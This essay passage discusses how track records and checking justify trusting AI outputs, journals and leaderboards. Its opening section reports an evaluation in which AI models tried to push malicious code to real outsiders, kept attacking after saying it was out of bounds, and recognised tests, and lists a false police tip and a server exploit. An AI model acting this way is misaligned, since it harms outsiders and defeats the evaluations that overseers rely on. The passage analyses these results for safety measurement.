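AISI then studied whether Mythos 5's attack was an isolated case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They also read the models' reasoning to see why attacks stopped.

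| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
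| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same clean record, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Its record is therefore evidence mainly about situations with similar obstacles.

Opus 5.5's record has a different weakness. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from the newer models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

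A simple model shows why it matters. If a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at rate $r$ whenever it doesn't suspect a test, its measured failure rate is

$$(1-a) \times r$$

A model that recognises 90% of tests and has a measured failure rate of 0.3% would fail 3% of the time in real use. If it recognised every test, we couldn't learn anything about $r$ from a clean record of any length. Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, but the example shows that more tests of the same kind don't solve the problem.

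The error can also go the other way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their conduct in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it the evaluation's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose had the opposite effect.

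Developers could help by measuring this effect for each model. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company published little about whether those choices became better or worse, so readers don't know which way to correct the results.

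Asking the model what it would do can't replace watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every sample. When the notes also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. A good record of answering questions about a rule therefore doesn't show that a model will follow the rule during a long task.

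A team can avoid some of these problems by building its record from random checks of ordinary work, as Dodge's plan does, because ordinary work contains no artificial scenario for the model to detect. These checks won't produce much evidence about rare disasters, though, and waiting for disasters to provide more is undesirable.

Anthropic responded to its findings roughly as a buyer following ISO 2859-1 would respond to a failing supplier. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action, including the police tip, attempts to get data without paying a fee, and the use of a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring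 reliably catches such behaviour.

### How users' approval changes with experience

Coding agents usually ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

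So experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance, but they watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. This resembles reduced inspection and could be sensible. Some of the change may have other causes, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, and the models improved in the meantime.

If all 750 sessions had gone well, were independent and used the same model, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.4%. That would justify skipping a 5-dollar check that catches 80% of failures when a failure costs less than about 1,560 dollars. It wouldn't justify letting the agent work unchecked on a company's customer database, where a failure could cost far more. Few users have such a record, because a new version of the model may arrive long before the 750th session.

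Manual approval can be a weak check too. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests may deserve approval, but people who click "yes" all day probably stop reading carefully. If a tired user catches only 10% of failures and each check still costs 5 dollars, the break-even failure rate rises from 0.625% to 5%. A quick glance costs much less than 5 dollars, so it may still be worthwhile, but it shouldn't count as a careful review in a track record.

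### Refusing answers by their source

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The moderators explained that too many of the answers were wrong but looked plausible, and that people were posting them faster than volunteers could check them. In terms of the checking rule, the failure rate was high, each check took a lot of work, and one more routine answer was worth little.

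Later evidence supports that judgement of the model at the time. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. Participants in its user study overlooked the errors 39% of the time, so readers who relied on their own checks would have accepted many wrong answers.

The ban was harder to enforce than to justify, because moderators had to know which answers came from AI, and detectors of AI text make mistakes. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing answers and suspending users only because a text looked AI-written, since it believed they were punishing innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June. The dispute ended in August with an agreement on what evidence they could use, and the ban stayed in place.

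The ban also rested on the record of a model that is now out of date. Today's models answer programming questions far better, and many programmers ask them directly instead of posting on the site. If a record counts only for the version that produced it, a bad record expires just as a good one does. But a site that refuses every AI answer collects no new evidence, so the people who run it may not notice when the reason for the ban no longer holds.

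There is still an argument for keeping such a ban. Anyone can get a model's answer in seconds, so a copy on Stack Overflow adds little even if it is right. The site's value may lie in answers from people who have tried the solution themselves.

### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have set different rules for AI use in contributions. In April 2024, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with AI language tools over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The operating system NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code has copyright problems and requires written approval from its core developers. Fedora, another Linux distribution, decided in October 2025 to allow AI assistance as long as the contributor takes responsibility for the result. The compiler project LLVM has required contributors since January 2026 to read and understand AI-generated code before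 asking anyone else to review it.

A complete ban on AI-generated code saves maintainers from judging each contribution. Besides poor quality, a project may fear that the code infringes somebody's copyright, which even perfect tests can't rule out. But maintainers often can't tell which code came from a model, so a ban mostly stops honest contributors. The project loses their good patches and still receives AI-generated code from people who don't disclose it.

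LLVM's rule makes the contributor, who wants the code accepted, check it first. In the example where a sound item is worth 20 dollars, a contributor's check that catches 80% of failures would cut the failure rate from 10% to about 2.2% among the items that reach the maintainers. The maintainers should refuse everything at 10%, but checking becomes worthwhile at 2.2%. However, they can't see whether the contributor really read the code.

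The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how quickly the balance can change. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after fewer than 5% of reports were describing real flaws, partly because of a flood of AI-generated ones. A few months later, he described much less junk and so many good reports that handling them still took hours a day. A rule refusing all AI-assisted reports might have been right in January, but by the summer it might have shut out many good ones.

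### Limits on submissions

Machine learning conferences have a similar shortage of reviewers. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, note that submissions to NeurIPS have more than tripled since 2021, to 30,709 in 2026. They estimate that experts spent 184,000 hours reviewing them.

Several organisers now limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25. ICLR also allows authors who have never published at a major venue to submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

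A cap on submissions per author limits how much of the reviewers' time one person can use, which seems fair when AI makes papers much easier to write but not to judge. We can justify it without assuming that prolific authors write bad papers. It also makes authors choose among their own papers, and they may know better than anyone which are weak. ICLR's new-author rule is closer to judging papers by their source, because it treats people differently depending on whether they have a track record.

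Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such limits in a model they fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments, and compared the limits with a "staged funnel", which changes the reviewing but lets everybody submit. In the funnel, an AI system first turns back papers with basic errors or unclear writing, about a fifth of the total. Other submitters then rank short summaries of the remaining papers in sets of ten. Only the top 30% of all submissions get three full reviews.

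| Rule | Papers kept from submission | Expert hours per paper written | Best 3% of papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 6.0 | 91% |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | 5.8 | 89% |
| Only papers with a previously accepted author | 9.8% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24.4% | 4.5 | 89% |
| Staged funnel | 0% | 3.4 | 99% |

ICLR's actual cap of 20 papers per author would save even less work than the new-author rule, since fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded it. A cap of two saves a quarter of the work. The papers it keeps out are worse on average than those authors still submit, but they include about 6% of the best papers.

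Limits based on a past acceptance do badly in the simulation because a past acceptance is a poor track record, often just one paper that got through a noisy check. After three simulated rounds, authors who had an accepted paper were only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the others. New authors made up 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule blocked.

The simulation probably underrates the limits, however. It assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else, so a rule that blocks them could hardly improve the selection. It also contains no low-effort papers, which ICLR introduced its cap partly to keep out. The limits are also easy to announce and apply, while the staged funnel would require a conference to rebuild its reviewing.

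The funnel's results also depend on guesses. Nobody has measured how well authors can judge papers from short summaries, and rivals might rank each other's work low on purpose. Arbuzov and colleagues tested the first problem by making the rankings of summaries three times as noisy as a full review. The funnel then accepted 86% of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, against 96% under the original assumption and 74% under today's system. Authors would also lose feedback, because most rejected papers would no longer get a written review.

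Arbuzov and colleagues also propose a way to find out when refusals have become a mistake. A random 5% of the papers that the AI system turns back would still continue to the next stage. At NeurIPS that would be about 300 papers a year. If none of them were good enough to accept, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of good papers among all those turned back. A website or software project that bans AI contributions could test its ban by letting a small random sample through to its reviewers.

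## What reliance on reputation does to incentives

When people rely on reputation, suppliers with a good one have a reason to do good work, because bad work could damage it. But suppliers can also protect their reputation in other ways, which get easier as fewer people check the work.

### When a good name is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask why a firm would deliver good quality when buyers can't see quality before they pay and no court enforces the promise. They conclude that the firm must earn a profit on good work. If the price only covers the cost, the firm loses nothing when its customers leave, so cheating is profitable even if every customer hears about it at once. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that good products have to sell for more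 than they cost to make.

Suppose a firm sells one item per period. If it delivers bad work once, it saves the difference between the two costs. With probability $d$, buyers find out before the next sale and stop buying. The firm then loses its profit on good work in every later period. At an interest rate of $r$ per period, that endless stream of profits is worth the profit divided by $r$ today. Good work pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

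$$d \times \frac{\text{price} - \text{cost of good work}}{r} \;\ge\; \text{cost of good work} - \text{cost of bad work}$$

If a seller charges 12 for work that costs 10 to do well and 6 to do badly, good work earns a profit of 2 per period. At an interest rate of 5%, that stream of profit is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40. Bad work saves 4, but a seller who is caught loses the 40, so the chance of detection has to be at least 10% to deter it. If each check catches 80% of bad work, buyers need to check one item in eight.

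There is some evidence that real firms respond this way. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean. Independent restaurants had a stronger incentive where more customers were regulars. Hygiene still improved significantly once restaurants had to post their inspection grades, so reputation alone had not been enough.

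For AI outputs, the supplier is the developer. Willison worries that Claude Code has no professional reputation to protect, but Anthropic has one. Developers can save money by testing less before a release or by serving a compressed model, and the fear of losing customers discourages both. But that fear can't prevent mistakes that the developer doesn't know how to fix.

Frequent purchases strengthen the incentive to do good work, because $r$, the interest rate between one purchase and the next, is lower when purchases are closer together. At 5% a year, the weekly rate is about 0.1%, so a firm that sells every week at the same prices would do good work even if buyers detected only about 0.2% of bad items.

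### What happens when people stop checking

People who trust a name tend to check its work less, which lowers $d$. If detection in the example falls from 10% to 5%, the expected loss from bad work drops from 4 to 2, while the saving stays at 4. The firm now gains by cheating, because its customers' trust has removed its incentive to do good work.

Buyers can make up for this by paying more. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the same work, shows that hard-to-detect quality has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The lowest price that keeps quality up is

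$$\text{price} = \text{cost of good work} + \frac{r}{d}\,(\text{cost of good work} - \text{cost of bad work})$$

Reliance on reputation also costs newcomers money. In Shapiro's model, buyers assume that an unknown seller's work is bad, so a newcomer has to sell good work for 6, losing 4 per period, until buyers notice that it is good. If they are as slow to notice good work as bad, this takes $1/d$ periods on average.

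| Chance of detection | Price needed for good work | Average periods until buyers notice a good newcomer | Newcomer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.20 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 10.40 | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 12.00 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 14.00 | 20 | 80 |
| 2% | 20.00 | 50 | 200 |

When buyers do little to check quality, established names can charge more and new ones struggle to get started. Shapiro (1982) argues in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly even when buyers are good at detecting quality, because it rewards quality only after a delay.

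Not everybody has to check. If 1,000 customers receive the same quality and share what they find, and each check still catches 80% of bad work, each customer needs to check only about one item in 7,600 for the chance of detection to reach 10%. This is a good argument for relying on a widely used model, as long as some users look carefully and publish the results. But everyone would prefer that somebody else did the checking. The rule for when a check is worthwhile includes only the benefit of catching a fault in the item at hand, so users who follow it will check less than would be best for all of them together.

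### How journals and authors responded

Journals can raise their impact factors without publishing better papers. Suppose the invented journal with an impact factor of 5.0 publishes 50 articles in 2025, and its editor persuades each article's authors to add two references to articles the journal published in 2023 and 2024. The 100 extra citations raise the impact factor to 6.0.

Wilhite and Fong, in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five said an editor had pressed them to cite the editor's journal more, without pointing to anything missing from the paper.

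In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations* (2016), Chorus and Waltman looked through three decades of citation data for signs that journals cite themselves to raise their impact factor. For each journal, they calculated what share of the citations to its articles from the last two years came from the journal itself, and divided it by the same share for its older articles. If the shares are 30% and 15%, the ratio is 2. A journal that cites itself for ordinary reasons should have a ratio near 1, because it has no reason to favour the two years that count towards the impact factor.

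The proportion of journals with high ratios was stable from the 1980s to the early 2000s, then rose sharply in every field of science. High ratios also correlated with reports of coercion in survey data. A high ratio doesn't prove manipulation by a particular journal, and the rise may have causes other than the growing importance of the impact factor. But the timing is consistent with that cause, and an innocent explanation would have to account for the preference for exactly those two years.

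Universities have also paid authors directly. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) reports that Chinese universities offered the first author of a paper in *Nature* or *Science* an average of almost $44,000 in 2016. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) found that, across countries, cash bonuses were associated with more submissions to *Science* but not with a matching rise in publications there. The bonuses seem to have added to referees' work without producing more good papers for readers. A bonus for acceptance gives authors a financial reason to get any paper past the referees, whether or not it is good.

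Heckman and Moktan found that economists with articles in the top five journals had much higher tenure rates. They argue that the pursuit of these journals encourages careerism at the expense of creative work. They present this as their assessment of the profession, and it would be hard to measure the work that went unwritten.

In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Brodeur and colleagues collected 50,000 statistical tests from three of the top five economics journals. They found too few results just short of statistical significance and too many that just reached it. They estimate that 10–20% of the barely significant results were there because authors had chosen an analysis that produced significance. The study didn't compare these journals with obscure ones, so it doesn't show that fame caused the distortion.

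### Simulated laboratories

Standards can fall without anyone cheating. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory tests 20 hypotheses a year, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. A hasty laboratory tests 60 a year, detects 25% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 15% of the false ones.

| | Careful laboratory | Hasty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
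| True findings per year | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| False findings per year | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Positive results to publish | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Share that are false | 36% | 84% |

A committee that counts papers will prefer the hasty laboratory almost four to one. That laboratory's students will get more of the jobs and take its methods with them.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated this process in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). Laboratories with more publications passed their methods on to more new laboratories. Over time the methods got worse and the share of false findings rose, although no simulated scientist was trying to deceive anyone. When some laboratories repeated others' studies, the decline slowed but didn't stop. In a model by Higginson and Munafò from the same year, the best career strategy is to run many small studies in search of novel results, and about half of the published conclusions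 are wrong.

These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, above all that evaluators reward the number of publications and rarely discover errors. The empirical evidence is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed about 60 years of behavioural research and found that studies had not become better at detecting small effects. This lack of improvement is disappointing, but milder than the steady decline in the simulation.

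### Selective testing on a model leaderboard

Chatbot Arena was the best-known leaderboard based on users' votes. Visitors typed a question, received answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one. The site scored each model by its wins and losses, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Tests on the real site also showed gains, even when the versions were identical.

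The operators replied that any developer could test as many models as it liked, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to test more. They also disputed the simulation and several of the paper's figures. In their view, private testing helps developers find the version that people like best.

After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, luck gives a model's score a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so a developer who tests ten identical versions and keeps the highest score gains about 10 points. The simulated gain of 100 points would require the versions' true scores to differ, with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Most of that gain would therefore come from picking a version that users actually prefer, which is ordinary product development. The gain from luck also fades as new votes come in after release.

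The operators' defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version people could download came 32nd. Anyone who chose the downloadable version because of the second-place rank was relying on a different version's results.

A version that wins votes is also not necessarily better at other tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. Developers who have the data can train for this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 openly available models together had received less than a third. In an experiment, adding this kind of data to a model's training more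 than doubled its win rate on a test that imitates the arena. The operators objected that the test was automated and did not measure real votes.

Less-known models were also at a disadvantage because the site showed closed models to visitors more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. A model's score is about three times as uncertain with a tenth of the votes, so a good newcomer takes longer to stand out from an average one. It is in the same position as the unknown seller in Shapiro's model.

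Benchmarks with fixed questions have a simpler weakness, because the questions can end up in the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. A benchmark score can therefore be inflated for some developers' models and accurate for others, and readers can't tell which from the published score alone.

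### Who supplies the record

Developers supply much of the evidence about their own models. Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer can see unreleased models, internal tests and most of what happens during training.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an unusually detailed look inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

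Anthropic had described the same development more cautiously. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

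The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. This does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a possible reading of its estimate. But a company summarising an uncertain estimate can report whichever side of the threshold suits it, and without METR's access nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the estimate was.

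Readers can't check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the missing parts include METR's reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

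In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can assume the worst about a seller who publishes no evidence, because a seller with good evidence would publish it. The argument fails if sellers have another good reason to withhold evidence. Anthropic has such a reason, because details of how to train models faster would help its competitors and speed up a technology it considers dangerous. Readers therefore can't infer much, good or bad, from the redactions in its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been published otherwise.

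Readers can't see the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's reputation, and opinions differ on how much they should trust it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that one member of the assessment team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

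On the other side, METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Such criticism is a better sign of independence than praise would be, but it is not conclusive, since Anthropic's leaders were already warning about the acceleration when the November assessment appeared.

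The terms of a review also affect how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It didn't use the veto and removed nothing. But if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be a favourable selection, like the best of ten scores on a leaderboard. For a November assessment, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

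### Reputations that confirm themselves

A bad reputation can cause the bad work that makes it accurate. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) models how this happens between employers and workers. The employers can't see directly who has invested in skills. If they expect few people in a group to be skilled, they demand stronger proof from its members. This makes the investment less worthwhile, so fewer members invest, which confirms the employers' expectation.

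The same could happen to AI developers. Suppose customers test each new model before buying it. A good model gets a clear pass 40% of the time and an unclear result otherwise. A bad model gets a clear fail 80% of the time and an unclear result otherwise. Customers buy after a clear pass. After an unclear result, they buy only if the model has at least a 75% chance of being good. Selling the model is worth 10 to its developer. Making it good costs 3 for three developers in ten, 6 for four, and 9 for the other three.

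| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Customers expect good models from | 70% of developers | 30% of developers |
| Chance that an unclear model is good | 87.5% | 56% |
| Customers buy after an unclear result | Yes | No |
| Chance of selling a good model | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of selling a bad model | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from making the model good | 8 | 4 |
| Developers who do so | 70% | 30% |

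Both groups have the same abilities and costs. Customers' expectations are correct for both groups, so a study of track records would support them. Yet if customers trusted the second group as much as the first for long enough, 70% of its developers would make good models too.

Too much trust also weakens incentives. If customers bought every model from a famous developer regardless of test results, its good and bad models would sell equally well, and the developer would gain nothing by making a good one.

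Evidence for such effects comes mostly from employment. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied cashiers in French grocery stores who worked under different managers on different days. Minority cashiers scanned items more slowly and were absent more often when their manager was biased against minorities. This was probably because biased managers interacted with them less, which is a different mechanism from Coate and Loury's. Nobody seems to have tested for the effect among journals or AI developers.

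### Names with more than one owner

The condition for good work assumes that a firm bears the whole loss when it damages its name. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, bad work by one firm reduces future sales for all of them. In the example with a future profit of 40, suppose 20 equal firms share the name. Each loses only 2 when it damages the name, so doing bad work to save 4 is profitable even if buyers always find out. The incentive to do good work can hold only if at most ten firms share the name.

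Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) examines how a group's past affects its current members' incentives. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by what the group has done before. New members may inherit a bad name from people who left long ago. Good behaviour then earns them little credit, which gives them less reason to behave well, so a temporary scandal can damage a group long after it ends.

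Models from different developers share a reputation when their outputs are all labeled "AI-generated". Stack Overflow banned AI answers because of one early model, and the ban covered every later model from every developer. A developer therefore bears only part of the blame for releasing an unreliable model and gets only part of the credit for releasing a reliable one.

A single developer's models are different, because one company owns the name and bears the loss. If a small Claude model sends the police a false tip, people may trust the larger Claude models less, and Anthropic has a reason to prevent that. This is closer to what economists call umbrella branding, where a firm sells several products under one name and so risks more with each one. Rasmusen extends Klein and Leffler's model to this case in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (2012) and finds that a firm can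 carry its reputation over to a new product only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. By that standard, a developer with close rivals for everything it sells can't expect its name to guarantee a new model. Tirole's point about inheritance still applies, since users often judge a new version by how older ones performed.

The name of an openly available model is closer to a truly shared one, because many companies can run Meta's Llama model and sell access to it under that name. Jin and Leslie found that franchised restaurants, whose owners bear only part of the damage to the chain, tended to rely on the chain's good name instead of protecting it. Similarly, a company that quietly serves a compressed Llama model keeps the whole saving but shares the damage with Meta and every other company that runs the model.

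## What research assessment reforms tried, and what carries over to AI

For more than a decade, reformers have tried to get evaluators to judge research by its content instead of its journal. Some reforms change which numbers evaluators may use, and others change what applicants submit or what journals publish.

### New rules for using numbers

In 2012, cell biologists meeting in San Francisco wrote the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Signatories pledge not to use journal metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", or in hiring, promotion and funding decisions.

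People disagree about how much DORA forbids. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI* (2022) argues that it clearly rules out basing decisions on impact factors alone, but doesn't explicitly rule out using journal metrics as one part of a decision. Varga and Kaltenbrunner (2025), in *RoRI NARRATIVES project*, report that grant reviewers have different ideas of what reform is for. DORA can be read as a narrow measure against impact factors or as a ban on every quantitative metric.

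A committee could also follow DORA to the letter and still judge papers by their journal. For example, economics departments that reward articles in the top five journals can do so with a list of those journals, without using an impact factor.

In the Leiden Manifesto of 2015, specialists in research metrics set out ten principles for using numbers well. For example, numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it, researchers should be able to check the data about themselves, and nobody should rank journals by the third decimal place of their impact factors.

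Larivière and colleagues proposed in 2016 that journals publishing their impact factors should also publish the citation distributions behind them. The invented journal with an impact factor of 5.0 would then have to show that 90 of its 100 articles had fewer than five citations. Readers would be less likely to mistake the average for a typical article's citation count, but they still couldn't tell where a particular paper falls in the distribution.

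In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told universities across the country to stop paying cash bonuses for papers and to stop treating paper counts and impact factors as direct evidence of quality. Evaluators were to read a few "representative works" by each researcher instead. In basic research, at least a third of these should in principle have appeared in Chinese journals, so the reform still included a rule about where papers were published.

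### New ways to present researchers and papers

The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment dates from July 2022. According to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on*, its signatories make four core commitments: to recognise diverse contributions to research, rely mainly on peer review supported by numbers, abandon inappropriate uses of journal metrics, and avoid rankings of institutions. Most signatories belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which helps them carry out these commitments. They must produce an action plan within a year and, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, complete one review of their own practices by 2027.

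A **narrative CV** asks applicants to describe their contributions in prose, including mentoring and teaching, instead of only listing publications. *What goes in a funder's Narrative CV* found that few funders require one, although the format gets a lot of attention.

The biology journal *eLife* tried to make its own name less important. Since 2023 it has published every paper it sends out for review, together with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment uses fixed terms to rate the significance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A hiring committee can therefore see what the reviewers thought of the paper, not only that it passed review.

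*eLife* editors still choose which submissions to review, and in 2025 they chose about a third. The journal's name is therefore still evidence about a paper, though weaker evidence than the assessment printed on it.

### How eLife lost its impact factor

Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) reported that Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, decided in November 2024 to index only part of *eLife* and stop giving it an impact factor. Clarivate made the decision under its policy on journals that separate publication from validation by peer review. Journals usually lose their impact factors for misconduct such as excessive self-citation, but *eLife* lost its own because of how it publishes. *eLife* also agreed to move from the journals collection to the preprints collection in Scopus, another large database.

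Rodgers and Pattinson, who both work for *eLife*, report that submissions to the journal fell 55%, from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. The new publishing model can't easily explain the drop, since it was already in place in 2024. But the changes in indexing may have contributed, so the loss of the impact factor isn't necessarily the whole cause. The drop varied widely between countries.

| Country | Fall in submissions, 2024 to 2025 |
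|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18% |
| France | 23% |
| India | about 25% |
| United States | 40% |
| Netherlands | 47% |
| Germany | 52% |
| Spain | 54% |
| Italy | 75% |
| China | 80% |

Rodgers and Pattinson use these figures to infer where evaluators still depend on impact factors. Italy fits, since its national research evaluation has openly used impact factors. The fall in China's figures suggests that impact factors and database listings still mattered to researchers there after the 2020 rules. It happened even though *eLife* stayed on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of top journals.

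The Netherlands fits this pattern less well. All 13 of its research universities have signed the European agreement, according to Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories*, and the country began its own reform programme in 2019. Yet submissions fell by nearly half. Dutch departments may not have changed as much as their universities promised, or young researchers may expect to apply for jobs in countries that haven't changed. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

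eLife's 2026 editorial *Scientific Publishing* argues that quality held up. Reviewers used the terms for significance and strength of evidence in about the same proportions before the new model, after it began, and after the journal lost its impact factor. But reviewers may grade a paper against what they are used to seeing in *eLife*, in which case a slow decline wouldn't show.

The number of papers that editors rejected without review fell by 61%, while the number they sent to review fell by 41%. The journal concludes that it lost mostly weak submissions. Editors may also have become less strict because they had fewer papers to choose from, although the stable ratings are some evidence against this.

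### Whether evaluators changed their practice

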